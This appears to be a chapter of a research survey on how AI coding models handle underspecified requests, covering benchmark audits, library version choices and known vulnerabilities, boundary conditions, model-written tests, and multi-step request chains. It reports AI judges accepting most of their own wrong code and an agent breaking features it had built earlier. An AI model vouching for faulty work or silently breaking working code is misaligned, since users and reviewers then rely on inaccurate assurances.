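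In one task, the agent must add Google Books as a data source for Open Library, an online book catalogue. The interface section specifies a function called `fetch_google_book`, the file it belongs in, its input (a 13-digit book number as text) and its output (the data from Google, or `None` if the request fails). A similar entry for `get_annotation` would have made the pylint task fair. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that such prompts may be more prescriptive than real requests. They test whether a model can build what someone has described in detail, but are a weaker test of how it handles gaps in the instructions.

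OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, estimated that about 30% of the 731 public tasks were still broken even with these additions. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks, which then went through two separate reviews. In one, AI agents investigated each task several times and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the 731). In the other, five engineers reviewed each task and identified 249 as broken (34.1%). Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed.

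Not all of these tasks lacked information. In one, the prompt's example began a line with one space, but the hidden tests required two, so a model that followed the prompt failed. Other tasks had tests too weak to catch incomplete fixes, which the engineers chose as the main problem for 9.4% of the benchmark. SWE-bench Verified has the same weakness. In *SWE-Proof* (2026), 26.8% of the patches that had passed all of Verified's tests failed additional tests. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro.

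The auditors counted a task as underspecified only if the hidden tests enforced something that a developer could not reasonably infer. The investigating agents could read the repository and run its tests, so they could check whether nearby code or the project's conventions resolved a gap in the prompt. If so, the ambiguity was reasonable, because a competent developer would look there too. By this standard, the missing name `get_annotation` is a real omission, because Pylint's existing code might show where a helper function belongs but not what someone will call a new one.

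Sometimes a test requires a different answer from the one nearby code suggests. In the Verified task django-16667, a date field crashed when someone submitted an extremely large year. Django already had code that caught other invalid dates and returned a fallback value. Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues (2026), in *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents*, looked at patches from 15 systems and found that 13 extended this code to catch the new error. The hidden test requires the exact text "0-0-0", which does not appear in the issue, and none of the 15 patches passed.

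SWE-Bench Pro's developers have since repaired the benchmark. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes 141 tasks whose main defect was a requirement that the tests enforced and the prompt left out. Engineers repaired 119 of these tasks, mostly by adding a short statement of an exact value, an order or a function's inputs and outputs, and discarded the other 22. They did not change the tests to fit the prompts. After each prompt was revised, a second engineer who had not seen the original task had to write a solution from the text alone and pass the hidden tests.

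In one repaired task, the program vuls has to list the applications on a Mac. If it can't read an application's name, it should use the folder's name instead. Agents' fixes returned `Sample.app`, but the test expected `Sample`. No system in the earlier trials had solved the task. Once the prompt included an instruction to remove the `.app` ending, all five systems in the new trial solved it. Some of these systems were newer, but it's unlikely that every earlier system was unable to remove the ending.

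Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the 642 tasks in the repaired benchmark. The researchers had also discarded 89 tasks and corrected faults in the grading software, so better prompts explain only part of the high score. Models may also have memorized some of the answers, because the fixes for these tasks are public and older than the models.

### Names that a user's other code needs

Most users don't have hidden tests, but many have other code that will use what the model writes. For example, a billing program might import a function called `get_total`, or a web page might read a field called `user_id`. If the user doesn't mention `user_id` and the model chooses `userId`, the new code can work by itself but fail when used with the web page.

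The benchmark figures don't show how often this happens in practice. SWE-bench hides the code that depends on the new names by design, but in everyday work that code is often in the same repository, where an agent can find it. The risk is greater when that code belongs to a customer or another team and the agent has no access to it.

Many names don't matter when the model chooses them, but other code can come to depend on them later. The user who wanted type hints in a diagram had no reason to care what a helper function was called. Debian's *test_utils.py*, a copy of one of pylint's test files, now refers to `pylint.pyreverse.utils.get_annotation` by its full path. An agent that renamed or moved the function while tidying up would break that test, even if pylint's diagrams stayed the same.

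A model that guesses names well in famous public projects may do worse in private ones. GPT-5.2 could recall `edit_only` because Django publishes its release notes, but a company's internal names are unlikely to appear in a model's training data.

A wrong name in the data can be harder to notice than a wrong function name, which usually causes an error as soon as another program tries to use it. For example, if a company checks its list of installed software against a list of unsafe applications, `Sample.app` may not match `Sample`, and the check will miss the unsafe application.

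## Missing versions: which library release the model assumes

The `edit_only` parameter that GPT-5.2 recalled in the Django task was only added in Django 4.1. In Django 4.0, code that uses it would stop with an error. Code can be correct for one release of a library and wrong for another, and requests often don't mention which release the user has.

A library is a package of ready-made code that other programs can use. Its developers publish it as a series of releases, each with a version number such as 2.31.0. By convention, they raise the first number when a release may break existing programs, the second when it adds features, and the third when it makes small fixes. Not every project follows this convention, as Cipollone, Titov and colleagues note in *LibEvoBench* (2026), so the version number alone doesn't show whether old code will still run.

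Python projects often list the libraries they need in a file called `requirements.txt`. The line `requests` lets the installer choose a release, usually the newest. The line `requests==2.31.0` is a version pin, which allows only that exact release. Pins help a program behave the same way on every computer, but they keep it on old code, with any security flaws that later releases fixed. A public catalogue gives each known flaw a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifier, and databases list the releases each flaw affects.

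### Calls that fail and calls that change

Code that doesn't match the installed release often causes an error. *Beyond Repository Boundaries* (Le-Anh, Le Hai and colleagues, 2026) describes a task that needed a function from w3lib, a library for handling web pages. The model wrote `base_url` for an argument named `baseurl` in the installed release, and the program crashed.

Other changes cause no error. After a Python upgrade, a program that used to print `Priority.HIGH` may print 3. Python's `sum()` function became more accurate for decimal numbers, so new totals may not match those stored in a company's ledger. Both examples come from *Accepted but Wrong* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of 60 documented changes in Python, Node.js (which runs JavaScript programs) and the database SQLite.

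The researchers assembled possible repairs from ready-made pieces of code and measured how many wrong ones would pass a check before release. A check on typical inputs passed 41% of the wrong repairs. Adding one input, written from the release notes to trigger the library change, cut this to 6.5%. The extra input was less effective in a smaller trial in which models wrote whole programs. GPT-5.6-luna, the strongest model there, made few mistakes, but 48% of its wrong programs that ran without errors still passed the stricter check.

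### The releases that models name

*Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces PinTrace, a benchmark of 1,000 Stack Overflow questions covering 267 Python libraries, to test which releases models choose. The researchers gave the questions to ten models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with two prompts. They asked for a comment with a version number beside each imported library in one prompt, and for a `requirements.txt` file with a version for each library in the other. They did not specify which versions to use in either prompt.

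| Result, from lowest to highest model | Versions in comments | Versions in `requirements.txt` |
|---|---|---|
| Library uses with a version | 27–95% | 6–59% |
| Tasks with a known vulnerability | 37–56% | 22–44% |
| Tasks that installed and passed a check of the code without running it | 20–63% | 45–67% |
| Tasks that passed tests, from a separate benchmark | 6–49% | 30–51% |

The format strongly affected how often the models gave versions. GPT-5.4 gave them for 95% of its library uses in comments but only 6% in the requirements file, where it mostly listed bare names despite the instruction. Qwen3-30B gave them more often in the file (59%) than in comments (27%).

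These prompts asked for version numbers, so the rates don't describe ordinary chat, where a model may write import lines without specifying versions. The study also didn't cover coding agents, which can install a library and check the result.

When the models named versions, they tended to name the same ones. In the comments, 75% of the versions given for requests, a library for fetching web pages, were 2.31.0, although the library has more than 50 releases. For the numerical library NumPy, 43% were 1.24.3. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the models' usual tendency to favour common answers, since an older release has had more time to appear in documentation and project files.

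The versions the models chose were also old. For each model, the researchers compared the median release date of the versions it named with its knowledge cutoff, the date when its training data ends. The gap ranged from 9 months for Kimi K2.5 to 31 months for Qwen3.5-397B, with GPT-5.4 at about 16. The gaps for Kimi and Qwen3.5 are uncertain because their developers don't publish cutoffs, so the researchers asked the models themselves. But the median release dates don't depend on the cutoffs, and they are only a month apart (July 2023 for Kimi and June 2023 for Qwen3.5), even though the models' reported cutoffs are 21 months apart.

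In the comment trials, about 11% of library uses had a version that the researchers couldn't match to a published release. Several models gave 4.8.0 for the image library OpenCV, whose Python releases have four-part numbers such as 4.8.0.74. An installer rejects a nonexistent version immediately, so the user at least learns there is a problem.

### Known vulnerabilities

A pinned version that installs without trouble can be a bigger problem than one that fails to install. In one of the study's examples, a model writes working code that uses `cryptography`, a library for encrypting data, and gives the version as 41.0.3 in a comment. That release installs normally but has seven known vulnerabilities (CVEs), and the user gets no warning unless they run a separate security check.

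When the models wrote versions in comments, between 36.7% and 55.7% of each model's tasks involved at least one release with a known vulnerability. Of the vulnerable releases, 63–75% had a flaw rated high or critical. Most of the CVEs (72–91%, depending on the model) were public before the model's cutoff. The vulnerable releases include the popular requests 2.31.0, so models that choose the same versions spread the same flaws across many unrelated programs.

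The study included only libraries with at least one CVE on record, so these rates would probably be lower for a random sample of libraries. A CVE in a library also doesn't mean that an attacker can exploit a particular program, because the program may never use the flawed part of the library.

When a model gave no version, the researchers filled in the newest release as of February 2026 and counted that release's vulnerabilities too. Django 6.0.1, the most common vulnerable release in the study, was probably filled in this way, since it is newer than most of the models' training data. Qwen3-30B had the lowest rate, 36.7%, but it also gave the fewest versions in comments, so many of its vulnerable releases may have been filled in as well.

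GPT-5.4's results give a rough idea of how much this matters. In the requirements file, it named few versions, and 28% of its tasks had a known vulnerability. Most of the vulnerable releases were ones the researchers had filled in. In comments, it named nearly all the versions, and the figure was 46%. The model's own choices therefore seem to have raised the rate considerably, but using the newest release everywhere would not have brought it to zero.

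Moving to a slightly newer release rarely eliminates all known CVEs. The study found 1,289 distinct vulnerable releases, and only 63 had an alternative without known CVEs in the same major version. For the rest, avoiding known CVEs requires switching to a different major version, where some calls in the generated code may no longer work.

### Pins that fail to install

Wang and colleagues also tested whether the named releases worked with the code. For each task, they installed the libraries in a clean Python 3.12 environment and ran a type checker, which analyzes code without running it and reports problems such as calls to functions that the installed release doesn't have. With versions in comments, 19.7–63.2% of tasks passed both steps, and failed installation was the most common problem for every model.

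They then ran 724 tasks from BigCodeBench, a benchmark of Python problems with tests. With versions in comments, nine of the ten models passed the tests on fewer than 20% of tasks. Each of these nine models wrote between 424 and 611 programs that hit an error before the tests could check anything. The tenth, GPT-5.4, had only 21 such errors and passed 48.6% of tasks, about the same share as with a requirements file.

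Some pins contradicted each other because two libraries needed incompatible releases of a third. Others needed an older version of Python. Many old releases depend on `distutils`, which Python removed in version 3.12. When the researchers repeated the BigCodeBench trial with Python 3.10, 91% of DeepSeek V3.2's tasks installed and passed the type checker, compared with 34% on Python 3.12. So the low compatibility rates partly reflect the choice of Python version for the main test, though 3.12 was already more than two years old by then.

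To test whether the versions were at fault rather than the code, the researchers took tasks that had failed to install and whose named releases had no known CVEs. They left the code unchanged and replaced the failing releases with ones up to three releases earlier or later, trying at most 40 combinations per task. This fixed the installation in 17–55% of cases, depending on the model. In 8–46% of cases, the code then also passed the type checker.

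Because the swap changed only the version, the original version must have caused the failures that the swap fixed. The researchers call version choice the primary cause of installation failures in general. The swap alone doesn't establish that for GPT-5.4, where it fixed only 11 of 64 cases, but the researchers tried only a few nearby releases, so version choice probably caused more of the failures than that. Installation also happens before the code runs, so the code can affect it only through the libraries it needs.

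### Supplying the version from outside

The researchers first tried telling the models to avoid versions with known CVEs. The share of tasks with a vulnerability barely changed, falling from 46.2% to 44.0% for GPT-5.4 and rising from 50.5% to 54.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Much of the relevant information was public before their training cutoffs, but the models apparently couldn't connect a version number to its CVEs from memory. The instruction did help some models choose releases that installed. On BigCodeBench, the share of Kimi's tasks that installed and passed the type checker rose from 33% to 60%.

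Giving the models a list of versions worked much better. For each library, the list named the newest release without a known CVE or, if every release had one, the release with the fewest. The share of tasks with a vulnerability fell to 10.9–27.6%. On BigCodeBench, roughly 80–90% of tasks now installed and passed the type checker, and 32–52% passed the tests. GPT-5.4, which had few installation problems to begin with, did slightly worse on the tests than before. Most installation failures disappeared when the versions came from a database, which also supports the earlier conclusion about these failures.

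Some vulnerabilities remained because about 9% of the libraries had no release free of known CVEs. The models also used libraries that weren't on the list and chose those versions themselves. The researchers had prepared the list in advance from the libraries in their dataset, but a practical tool would have to look up versions after the model had chosen its libraries. Wang and colleagues recommend checking the result with a program such as pip-audit, which compares installed Python packages with a database of known vulnerabilities.

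Many package managers create a lock file, which records the exact release of every library in a project, including those that other libraries need. In an existing project, a coding agent can often read this file instead of guessing. This solves the compatibility problem but not the security one, because the recorded releases may be old and vulnerable.

### Code written for a different release

Even when a prompt gives the right version number, a model may not know what that release contains. *GitChameleon 2.0* (Misra, Islah and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 328 problems based on changes in 26 Python libraries. Each prompt named the exact release to use, and hidden tests ran with that release installed.

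In one problem, GPT-4o mini had to draw a violin plot, a chart of how values are distributed, with version 0.13.0 of the seaborn library. It set the smoothing with the argument `bw`, which is deprecated in that release and replaced by `bw_method` and `bw_adjust`, so the test rejected the answer. Developers advise against using deprecated arguments and may remove them later, but the arguments often keep working for a while. A user might therefore have seen the chart, perhaps with a warning, and run into trouble only after a later upgrade.

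The best models of early 2025 solved 48–51% of the problems on the first attempt. When the researchers showed the models the error from a separate, visible test and let them try again, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score rose from 49% to 66% and GPT-4.1 mini's from 44% to 68%. The models could therefore recover much of the missing knowledge if something ran the code and reported the failure.

In the more recent *LibEvoBench*, Cipollone and colleagues tested models on 29 releases of NumPy, SciPy and PyTorch, three libraries for scientific computing and machine learning. They compared functions that stayed the same across all the releases with functions that changed or were added or removed. GPT-5.4 scored 92.0% on the unchanged functions and 86.4% on the others, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 89.3% and 82.4%. The gap was widest for the newest releases. These scores aren't comparable with those from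 GitChameleon because every GitChameleon problem involves a known breaking change.

Adding the version number to the prompt did not improve the models' choice of function. Describing what the function should do raised accuracy by 10–20 points, probably because it made the task clearer, not because it told the model about a particular release. Some of the wrong arguments the models gave belonged to another release. The models had no tools and, in the main test, no time to reason. Letting three of them reason about the PyTorch questions raised their scores, but the gap still grew towards newer releases.

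Le-Anh and colleagues compared several kinds of help on 316 tasks, each run once with older and once with newer releases of the libraries involved. These are the shares of tasks that Kimi K2.5 solved on the first attempt:

| Information in the prompt | Older releases | Newer releases |
|---|---|---|
| The task only | 31.5% | 41.4% |
| Library name and version | 35.3% | 44.3% |
| Documentation for that version | 35.6% | 40.4% |
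| Source code of the installed library | 37.7% | 46.3% |

The version number seems to have helped Kimi a little, although the prompt also named the library, which may explain part of the gain. For the other two models, the effect ranged from a two-point gain to a slight loss. All three models had their best first-attempt results when given source code. CrossCoder, the system that supplied it, reads the project's dependency files, finds the code for the exact releases listed there and shows the model the relevant parts. In the w3lib task, this led the model to write `baseurl`.

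The benefit depends on how often versions are the problem. Most failures on the 316 tasks were programs that ran but gave wrong results, and adding the library's source code hardly changed their number. On two benchmarks of more ordinary repository tasks, leaving out the library code lowered CrossCoder's scores by less than one percentage point.

Documentation helps only if the model follows it. In *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 270 changes from Python libraries and asked 11 models to write an example of each. The changes postdated the models' training data, so the instructions could conflict with what the models had learned. When the prompt contained only a short description of the change, about a quarter of the answers ignored it. With full documentation, 7% still did, and about a third of the remaining programs failed to run.

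In one case, the prompt described `unique_values`, a function that NumPy added in version 2.0. GPT-4o mini called the older function `unique` instead and used the new name for a variable. Both functions find the distinct values in a list, so this substitution may do little harm, but the model ignored an explicit instruction and the accompanying documentation.

GPT-4o mini was the strongest of the 11 models, and all of them are now old, so the exact rates are a poor guide to current systems. The effect of each kind of help is more informative. With a short description, GPT-4o mini wrote a program that used the change and ran in 153 of the 270 cases. Full documentation raised this to 195, and asking the model to reason first and check its own answer raised it to 215. Even with all this help, nearly half of the programs across the 11 models that used the change but failed to run had faults unrelated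 to versions, such as syntax errors.

### Default languages and libraries

A new project has no lock file, and the user may not have chosen a library or even a programming language. The eight models that Twist and colleagues tested, all from 2024 or earlier, chose Python for 90–97% of benchmark tasks that didn't specify a language. The exception was a set of tasks whose reference solutions are in Java, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet used Java for 54% and Python for 39%. The wording of a task can therefore shift the default even when it doesn't name a language.

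The models tended to choose older libraries, much as the versions in PinTrace tended to be older. When the researchers asked for the initial code of a web server, 88% of the answers used Flask (released in 2010) and 9% used FastAPI (2018). For tasks with tabular data, the models often used pandas, also from 2010, and never used Polars, a newer library with similar functions. The researchers judged the newer libraries' momentum by how quickly they gained GitHub stars, which measures popularity rather than quality. Flask and pandas are reasonable choices for many projects, and because they are older, users can find plenty of help with them.

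Models also tended not to use the languages they recommended: a model's top-ranked language was the one it used most in only 7 of the 40 combinations of model and new project. Coding agents may behave differently in established projects. Twist and colleagues cite early evidence from 2026 that agents there use a wider range of libraries and are more disciplined about adding new ones.

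## Missing boundary conditions: code that passes the visible tests and breaks an unstated rule

A program written for the wrong library version often crashes the first time someone runs it. But when a request leaves out a boundary condition, meaning the required behaviour at the limits of the input, the code may run well for a long time, because the model's choice for zero or an empty list matters only when someone enters one.

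Haeri and Ghelichi (2026), in *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*, collected examples by giving Claude models short requests for Python functions. One function divides an amount of money among a number of people. Given 10 cents and zero people, the generated code returns an empty list, but the researchers wanted an error. The shares should add up to the full amount, and an empty list leaves the 10 cents unaccounted for. The model handled this case explicitly, with a line that returns an empty list when the number of people is zero or less. Without that line, Python would have stopped with a division error and the caller would have noticed.

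Another function, `paginate`, returns one page of a list and should reject page numbers below 1. The generated code doesn't check. The call `paginate([1, 2, 3], 0, 2)` asks for page 0 with two items per page, and the code handles it like this:

1. The start position is (page − 1) × page size, which is (0 − 1) × 2 = −2.
2. The end position is the start plus the page size, which is −2 + 2 = 0.
3. Python counts negative positions from the end of the list, so −2 means the second-to-last item. In a list of three, that is position 1, counting from zero.
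4. The code returns everything from position 1 up to, but not including, position 0. Nothing fits, so the result is an empty list.

An empty list is also the correct answer for a page past the end, so the caller can't tell an invalid page number from the end of the data. A program that starts at page 0 and stops at the first empty page would treat a non-empty list as empty. Page −1 is worse because the same arithmetic gives the positions −4 and −2, and the code returns [1], which looks like a real page.

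Missing checks also occur outside Python exercises. In *Unreliable in Practice?*, Nogueira, Vieira and colleagues (2026) studied 86,726 generated programs that had failed to compile or crashed, written in four compiled languages, and found that the code often omitted basic input validation. Their sample contains only faulty programs, so it doesn't show how common the problem is in generated code overall.

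### Tests written from rules

A popular safeguard is to have a model write tests, run them and repair the code until it passes. Haeri and Ghelichi examined whether such tests catch missing boundary conditions, and what the test writer needs to know. For each of eight functions, they wrote a list of four or five rules, such as "the page number must be at least 1, otherwise raise an error". The experiment then had four steps:

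1. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each wrote three drafts of every function from the request alone, which made 48 drafts.
2. Sonnet wrote tests without seeing the drafts. The researchers varied what it received, from the bare request to the full list of rules.
3. Sonnet repaired the drafts that failed its tests.
4. Hidden tests, written by the researchers and broader than the rules, judged the final code.

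Of the 48 drafts, 30 were faulty. The number that Sonnet's tests caught depended heavily on the information it had:

| What the test writer received | Faulty drafts caught, of 30 |
|---|---|
| The request | 0 |
| The request, with twice as many tests to write | 3 |
| The request, with an instruction to plan the cases first | 2 |
| The request, with an instruction to test invalid and extreme inputs | 18 |
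| The request and the rules as a paragraph | 27 |
| The request and the rules as a list, with one test per rule | 30 |

After one round of repair, all 48 programs were correct when the tests came from the list of rules. With the instruction to test invalid and extreme inputs, 60% were correct, and with no tests, 38% were.

A test writer who knows the rules unsurprisingly catches more violations of them, but extra tests or a planning step achieved little without the rules. The general instruction about invalid inputs worked for the obvious cases. It led Sonnet to catch the page-number fault in all six drafts of `paginate`, but only two of six faulty drafts of `clamp`, a function that keeps a number between a lower and an upper limit. Few people would think to test swapped limits unless a rule mentioned them, but with a lower limit of 10 and an upper limit of 0, the generated code turns 5 into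 10 without raising an error.

The exact size of the advantage is uncertain. The 30 faulty drafts are all six drafts of five functions, so the main result rests on only a few gaps. When the researchers had Sonnet write new tests for the same drafts through a different service, the tests caught all 30 even without the rules. Across six models that wrote tests in this second trial, detection ranged from 50% to 100% without the rules and from 93% to 100% with them.

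Rules also kept the tests from rejecting correct code. On three trickier functions, tests written without rules raised false alarms in 33% of checks, while tests written from rules raised none. One of these functions converts a number into a spreadsheet column name, so that 1 becomes A. All three sets of tests written without rules required an error for 0, but the researchers' own version returns an empty string. Zero is also an invalid input for the money function, but there the correct response was an error rather than an empty result. The right response depends on what the person who wants the function has decided.

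That limits how far a model can fill in the rules by itself. When Sonnet derived the rules from the request, tests based on them caught only 47% of the faulty drafts. Its rules for `clamp`, for example, covered equal limits but not swapped ones. When the researchers told it to focus on errors and boundaries, the tests caught every faulty draft, but false alarms rose from 0% to 33% because Sonnet still had to guess some of the rules. It made up a rule that Roman numerals must be in capitals, for instance, and its test rejected a correct program that accepted "iv".

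The rules did not help when requests were already complete. Five models wrote 360 programs for 24 HumanEval problems, and only 22 were faulty. Tests written from rules caught 13 of the faulty programs, and tests written without rules caught 14. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) reports that model-written tests in general caught at most about 30% of faults, even with inputs known to trigger the faults and a description of the intended behaviour.

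### Why a model's own tests miss the gap

An unstated assumption can affect which inputs a model tests or which results its tests require. If the model's code doesn't handle page 0, its tests may leave out page 0 too. If the code returns an empty list when splitting money among zero people, the test will probably require an empty list. The code passes in both cases because the tests share its assumption.

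*On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) compared the tests that models write with and without faulty code in the conversation, using five models and programming tasks from three benchmarks. The study excluded programs that failed more than half of the benchmark's tests, because their faults would be too easy to catch. Each model wrote tests either in the conversation that contained the faulty code, as happens when a user asks for a function and then for tests, or in a new conversation with only the task description. Tests written in the same conversation as the code caught about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests written in a new conversation.

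The models seem to have treated existing code as the specification. When a prompt contained the code, adding the task description raised fault detection by only 1.9 percentage points on average. Tests written from prompts with the code often ran the faulty part of the program at least as frequently as tests written without it, but they caught fewer faults because their expected results were more often wrong. In an example from *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026), a model given the correct version of a text-comparison function wrote a test requiring "true", while a model given the faulty version required "false" for the same case.

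Haeri and Ghelichi found the same effect when they added the code from 24 faulty drafts to the test writer's prompt. Tests written without the rules caught seven of the drafts before the code was added and none afterward. Tests written from the rules caught all 24 both times, because the rules still contradicted the code.

Writing the tests separately from the code helps even when the request is vague. Konstantinou and colleagues repeated their comparison with weakened task descriptions, and tests based on the weakened description alone still caught 11 to 14 percentage points more faults than tests based on the original description and the code. But a new conversation removes only the code, and the model keeps its defaults. This may be one reason the independent tests still missed three quarters of the faults. Another is that the faults were selected for being hard to catch.

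### Three meanings of "unset"

Developers' tests can leave the same kind of gap. In *Retrofitting Code Using LLMs to Support Exceptional Behavior*, Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed the error-raising code from 304 Java methods and asked models to restore it. They gave the models the developers' tests, which show when an error should occur.

One method comes from a library for the blogging site Tumblr. A video post can contain either an uploaded file or an embed code, which is a piece of HTML that displays a video, but not both. The developer's test sets the embed code to "something", adds a file and expects an error. So the method must reject the file unless the embed code is unset. In Java, programmers use at least three checks for unset text. They may check for null (no value at all), for null or empty text, or for null, empty or blank text, where blank means only spaces. The three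 checks treat a new file differently:

| Current embed code | "Unset" means null | "Unset" includes empty text | "Unset" includes blank text |
|---|---|---|---|
| null | Accepts the file | Accepts the file | Accepts the file |
| Empty text | Error | Accepts the file | Accepts the file |
| Only spaces | Error | Error | Accepts the file |
| "something" | Error | Error | Error |

The developer's test covers only the last row, where all three checks agree. The original code used the first check, and the open model Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B wrote the second. The model's check lets a post with both fields filled in reach Tumblr's server, which the original code prevented. One could still defend the model's choice, because an empty embed code contains no video.

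When the researchers gave Qwen extra information about the surrounding program, it restored error handling that passed all the developers' tests for 263 methods. In 24.7% of these, the code behaved differently from the original. Most of the differences (63%) were like the Tumblr case, where the new code accepted some input that the original rejected. Without the extra information, fewer methods passed (223), but about the same share differed (25.6%). The extra information apparently helped Qwen write working code but didn't establish which inputs the developer wanted to reject. Qwen 2.5 is an old model and newer ones may do better, but they would still have to choose among three checks that all fit the word "something".

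### Removing requirements on purpose

Unlike the Tumblr test, which was incomplete by accident, the prompts in *DevIntent* (Haing, Vidra and Setty, 2026) had requirements removed deliberately to count how often models broke them. The researchers wrote a full prompt for each of 49 HumanEval+ problems, stating every requirement and sometimes adding one that the original lacked. They then cut some of the requirements by hand and kept the core task. Each problem has one stated test, which a program can pass without meeting the removed requirements, and up to three hidden tests, one for each removed requirement.

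Their measure, the Intent Violation Rate, counts only programs that pass the stated test:

Intent Violation Rate = programs that fail at least one hidden test / programs that pass the stated test

Each model wrote five programs per problem. If all five pass the stated test and two fail a hidden test, the rate for that problem is 40%. The overall rate is the average over all problems where at least one program passed the stated test.

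For this to work, the stated test must not depend on a removed requirement. Otherwise, a program that misses the requirement would fail the stated test and not be counted. The researchers checked the 49 problems for such leakage, and nine failed. Some stated tests expected the wrong type of output, and others checked a requirement that was supposed to be hidden. The researchers corrected all nine, then ran HumanEval+'s reference solutions on every test and found two more faulty problems, one of which had the wrong value for a median. After these repairs, the reference solutions passed every test.

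Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed the stated test 94.3% of the time and had an Intent Violation Rate of 54.5%. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 passed 92.7% of the time and had a violation rate of 63.5%. With so few problems, the difference in violation rates could be due to chance. The paper calls the stated test visible to the models, but its published prompt template includes only the shortened description, so the models may have written their programs without seeing any test.

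Haing and colleagues don't group the failures by type of requirement. They report them by the order in which they listed the requirements. Sonnet failed the first hidden test in 42.9% of cases, the second in 28.9% and the third in 15.4%, and GPT-4.1 shows the same decline. They suggest that the first requirement they removed was often the most central one, but the order was not a formal ranking. Individual problems are easier to interpret:

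| Shortened request | Removed requirement | Violations by both models |
|---|---|---|
| Return the prime factors of a number | List them in ascending order | None |
| Return the unique elements of a list | Sort them in ascending order | All |
| Return a sorted copy of a list | Sort downwards if the first and last elements have an even sum | All |
| Swap upper and lower case | Reverse the text if it contains no letters | All |

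The first two rows involve almost the same requirement. Models satisfied it for prime factors because the usual method finds the smallest factors first, whereas finding unique elements doesn't require sorting. So a model can satisfy an unstated requirement by doing what it would have done anyway.

### Requirements that nobody could infer

A developer asked only to swap upper and lower case has no reason to reverse a text without letters. This task is clearly underspecified by the standard that OpenAI's auditors applied to SWE-Bench Pro. If many of the 49 problems are like it, the Intent Violation Rate depends as much on what information the researchers deleted as on the models.

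The results for individual problems give this objection some support. For 25 problems, every counted Sonnet program broke a hidden requirement, and every counted GPT-4.1 program for those problems did too. This overlap between models from different companies could mean that the prompts lacked essential information or that the models share the same defaults. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

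Giving the same models the full prompts would help show how many violations were ordinary programming mistakes, but Haing and colleagues ran only the reference solutions on the complete set of tests. As a rough substitute, Haeri and Ghelichi found that Sonnet 4.6 got three of 72 HumanEval programs wrong, or about 4%, when given full problem descriptions. The problems and tests were different, but ordinary mistakes probably explain little of a 54.5% violation rate. Most of the violations seem to come from removing the requirements.

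The rate is best understood as how often the models' defaults conflict with requirements that one person chose to remove. A different person might have removed easier or harder ones. The program is wrong whether or not a model could have inferred the missing requirement, but the remedy differs. A better model might infer that a list of unique values should be sorted if the surrounding code relies on sorted lists, but no model can work out the rule about reversing text, so the user has to supply it.

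A model could at least mention what the request left open. DevIntent can't measure whether Sonnet or GPT-4.1 would have done so, because the prompt told them to return only the function, with no explanation.

### Later work on top of an undetected mistake

In a real project, each request builds on the code from the last one. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, study what happens when that code contains a mistake nobody has noticed. Their benchmark, BOBA-Bench, has 280 chains of 20 consecutive requests, reconstructed from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. The agent handles each request in a new conversation, starting from the code left by the previous one. Hidden tests check the code after every request, but the agent never sees the results.

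The ten agents tested, including ones running on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, completed 95% of requests on average when each request was given on its own. In chains of requests, they produced final code that passed every hidden test only 51% of the time.

These two figures alone don't show that mistakes cause further mistakes. If every request had an independent 95% chance of success, all 20 would succeed in about 36% of chains (0.95²⁰). The agents got through 39% of chains without missing a request or breaking a test that had passed, close to that prediction. The 51% figure is higher because it includes chains in which an agent repaired earlier damage by the end.

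There is more direct evidence in what happens right after an undetected mistake. For three models, the researchers compared attempts at the same requests on the agent's faulty code and on the developers' correct code:

| Model | Failed on code with an undetected mistake | Failed on the developers' code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 21.8% | 13.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 28.5% | 13.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 25.0% | 5.6% |

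The difference for Fable 5 could be chance, but the other two differences are clear. These counts include only failures of the new request's own tests, so the old mistake isn't counted twice. *ChainSWE* (2026) supports the finding with shorter chains of bug fixes. Of 663 failures on the second or third bug, 318 (48%) disappeared when the agent started from correct code.

The agents' own tests were poor predictors of failure on the hidden tests. Agents ran tests before 97% of submissions, but work that had passed a local test run still failed the hidden tests 8.3% of the time, compared with 8.6% for all submissions. Reviews by AI models were hardly better. Ten models judged finished implementations, half of which were wrong, and were right 53% of the time. The three GPT models accepted 68–82% of their own wrong implementations and 37–52% of those by other models, although they didn't know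 who had written the code. They were also more likely to accept their own correct code, so they may favour a familiar style.

Missing instructions don't explain all of these mistakes. Language models wrote the specifications from the developers' tests, and three models from different companies all had to rate each specification as complete enough. AI judges sorted 4,787 failed requests by cause. In 31%, the agent had broken something that already worked, and in 18% it had left out part of the written specification. In 795 cases (17%), a judge that could run the code labeled a hidden test as stricter than the specification or in conflict with it. These cases are the closest to the gaps in DevIntent. The labels are rough, since two AI judges assigned the same cause to only 55% of a sample from an earlier run.

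Some of the broken features still involve an unstated rule. In one chain, GPT-5.6 had to let users combine several decorators (wrappers that add behaviour to a function). The agent checked the project's history, saw that the decorators were new, and concluded that there was no earlier behaviour to preserve. It then redesigned them. But it had added those decorators itself while handling an earlier request, and two of that request's tests now failed. The new request included no instruction to keep the old behaviour, though that behaviour was visible in the code.

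When the researchers told agents only that verification had failed and allowed one repair after each failed request, the share of completed chains rose from 51% to 59%. In a related trial with five models, the next request failed 3–12% of the time after a successful repair and 23–31% of the time when the mistake remained. Part of that gap may arise because agents repaired the easier mistakes. The repair attempts also increased, by 3 to 9 percentage points, the share of chains in which an agent broke a working feature.

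## Asking the same question many times: when every attempt makes the same wrong guess

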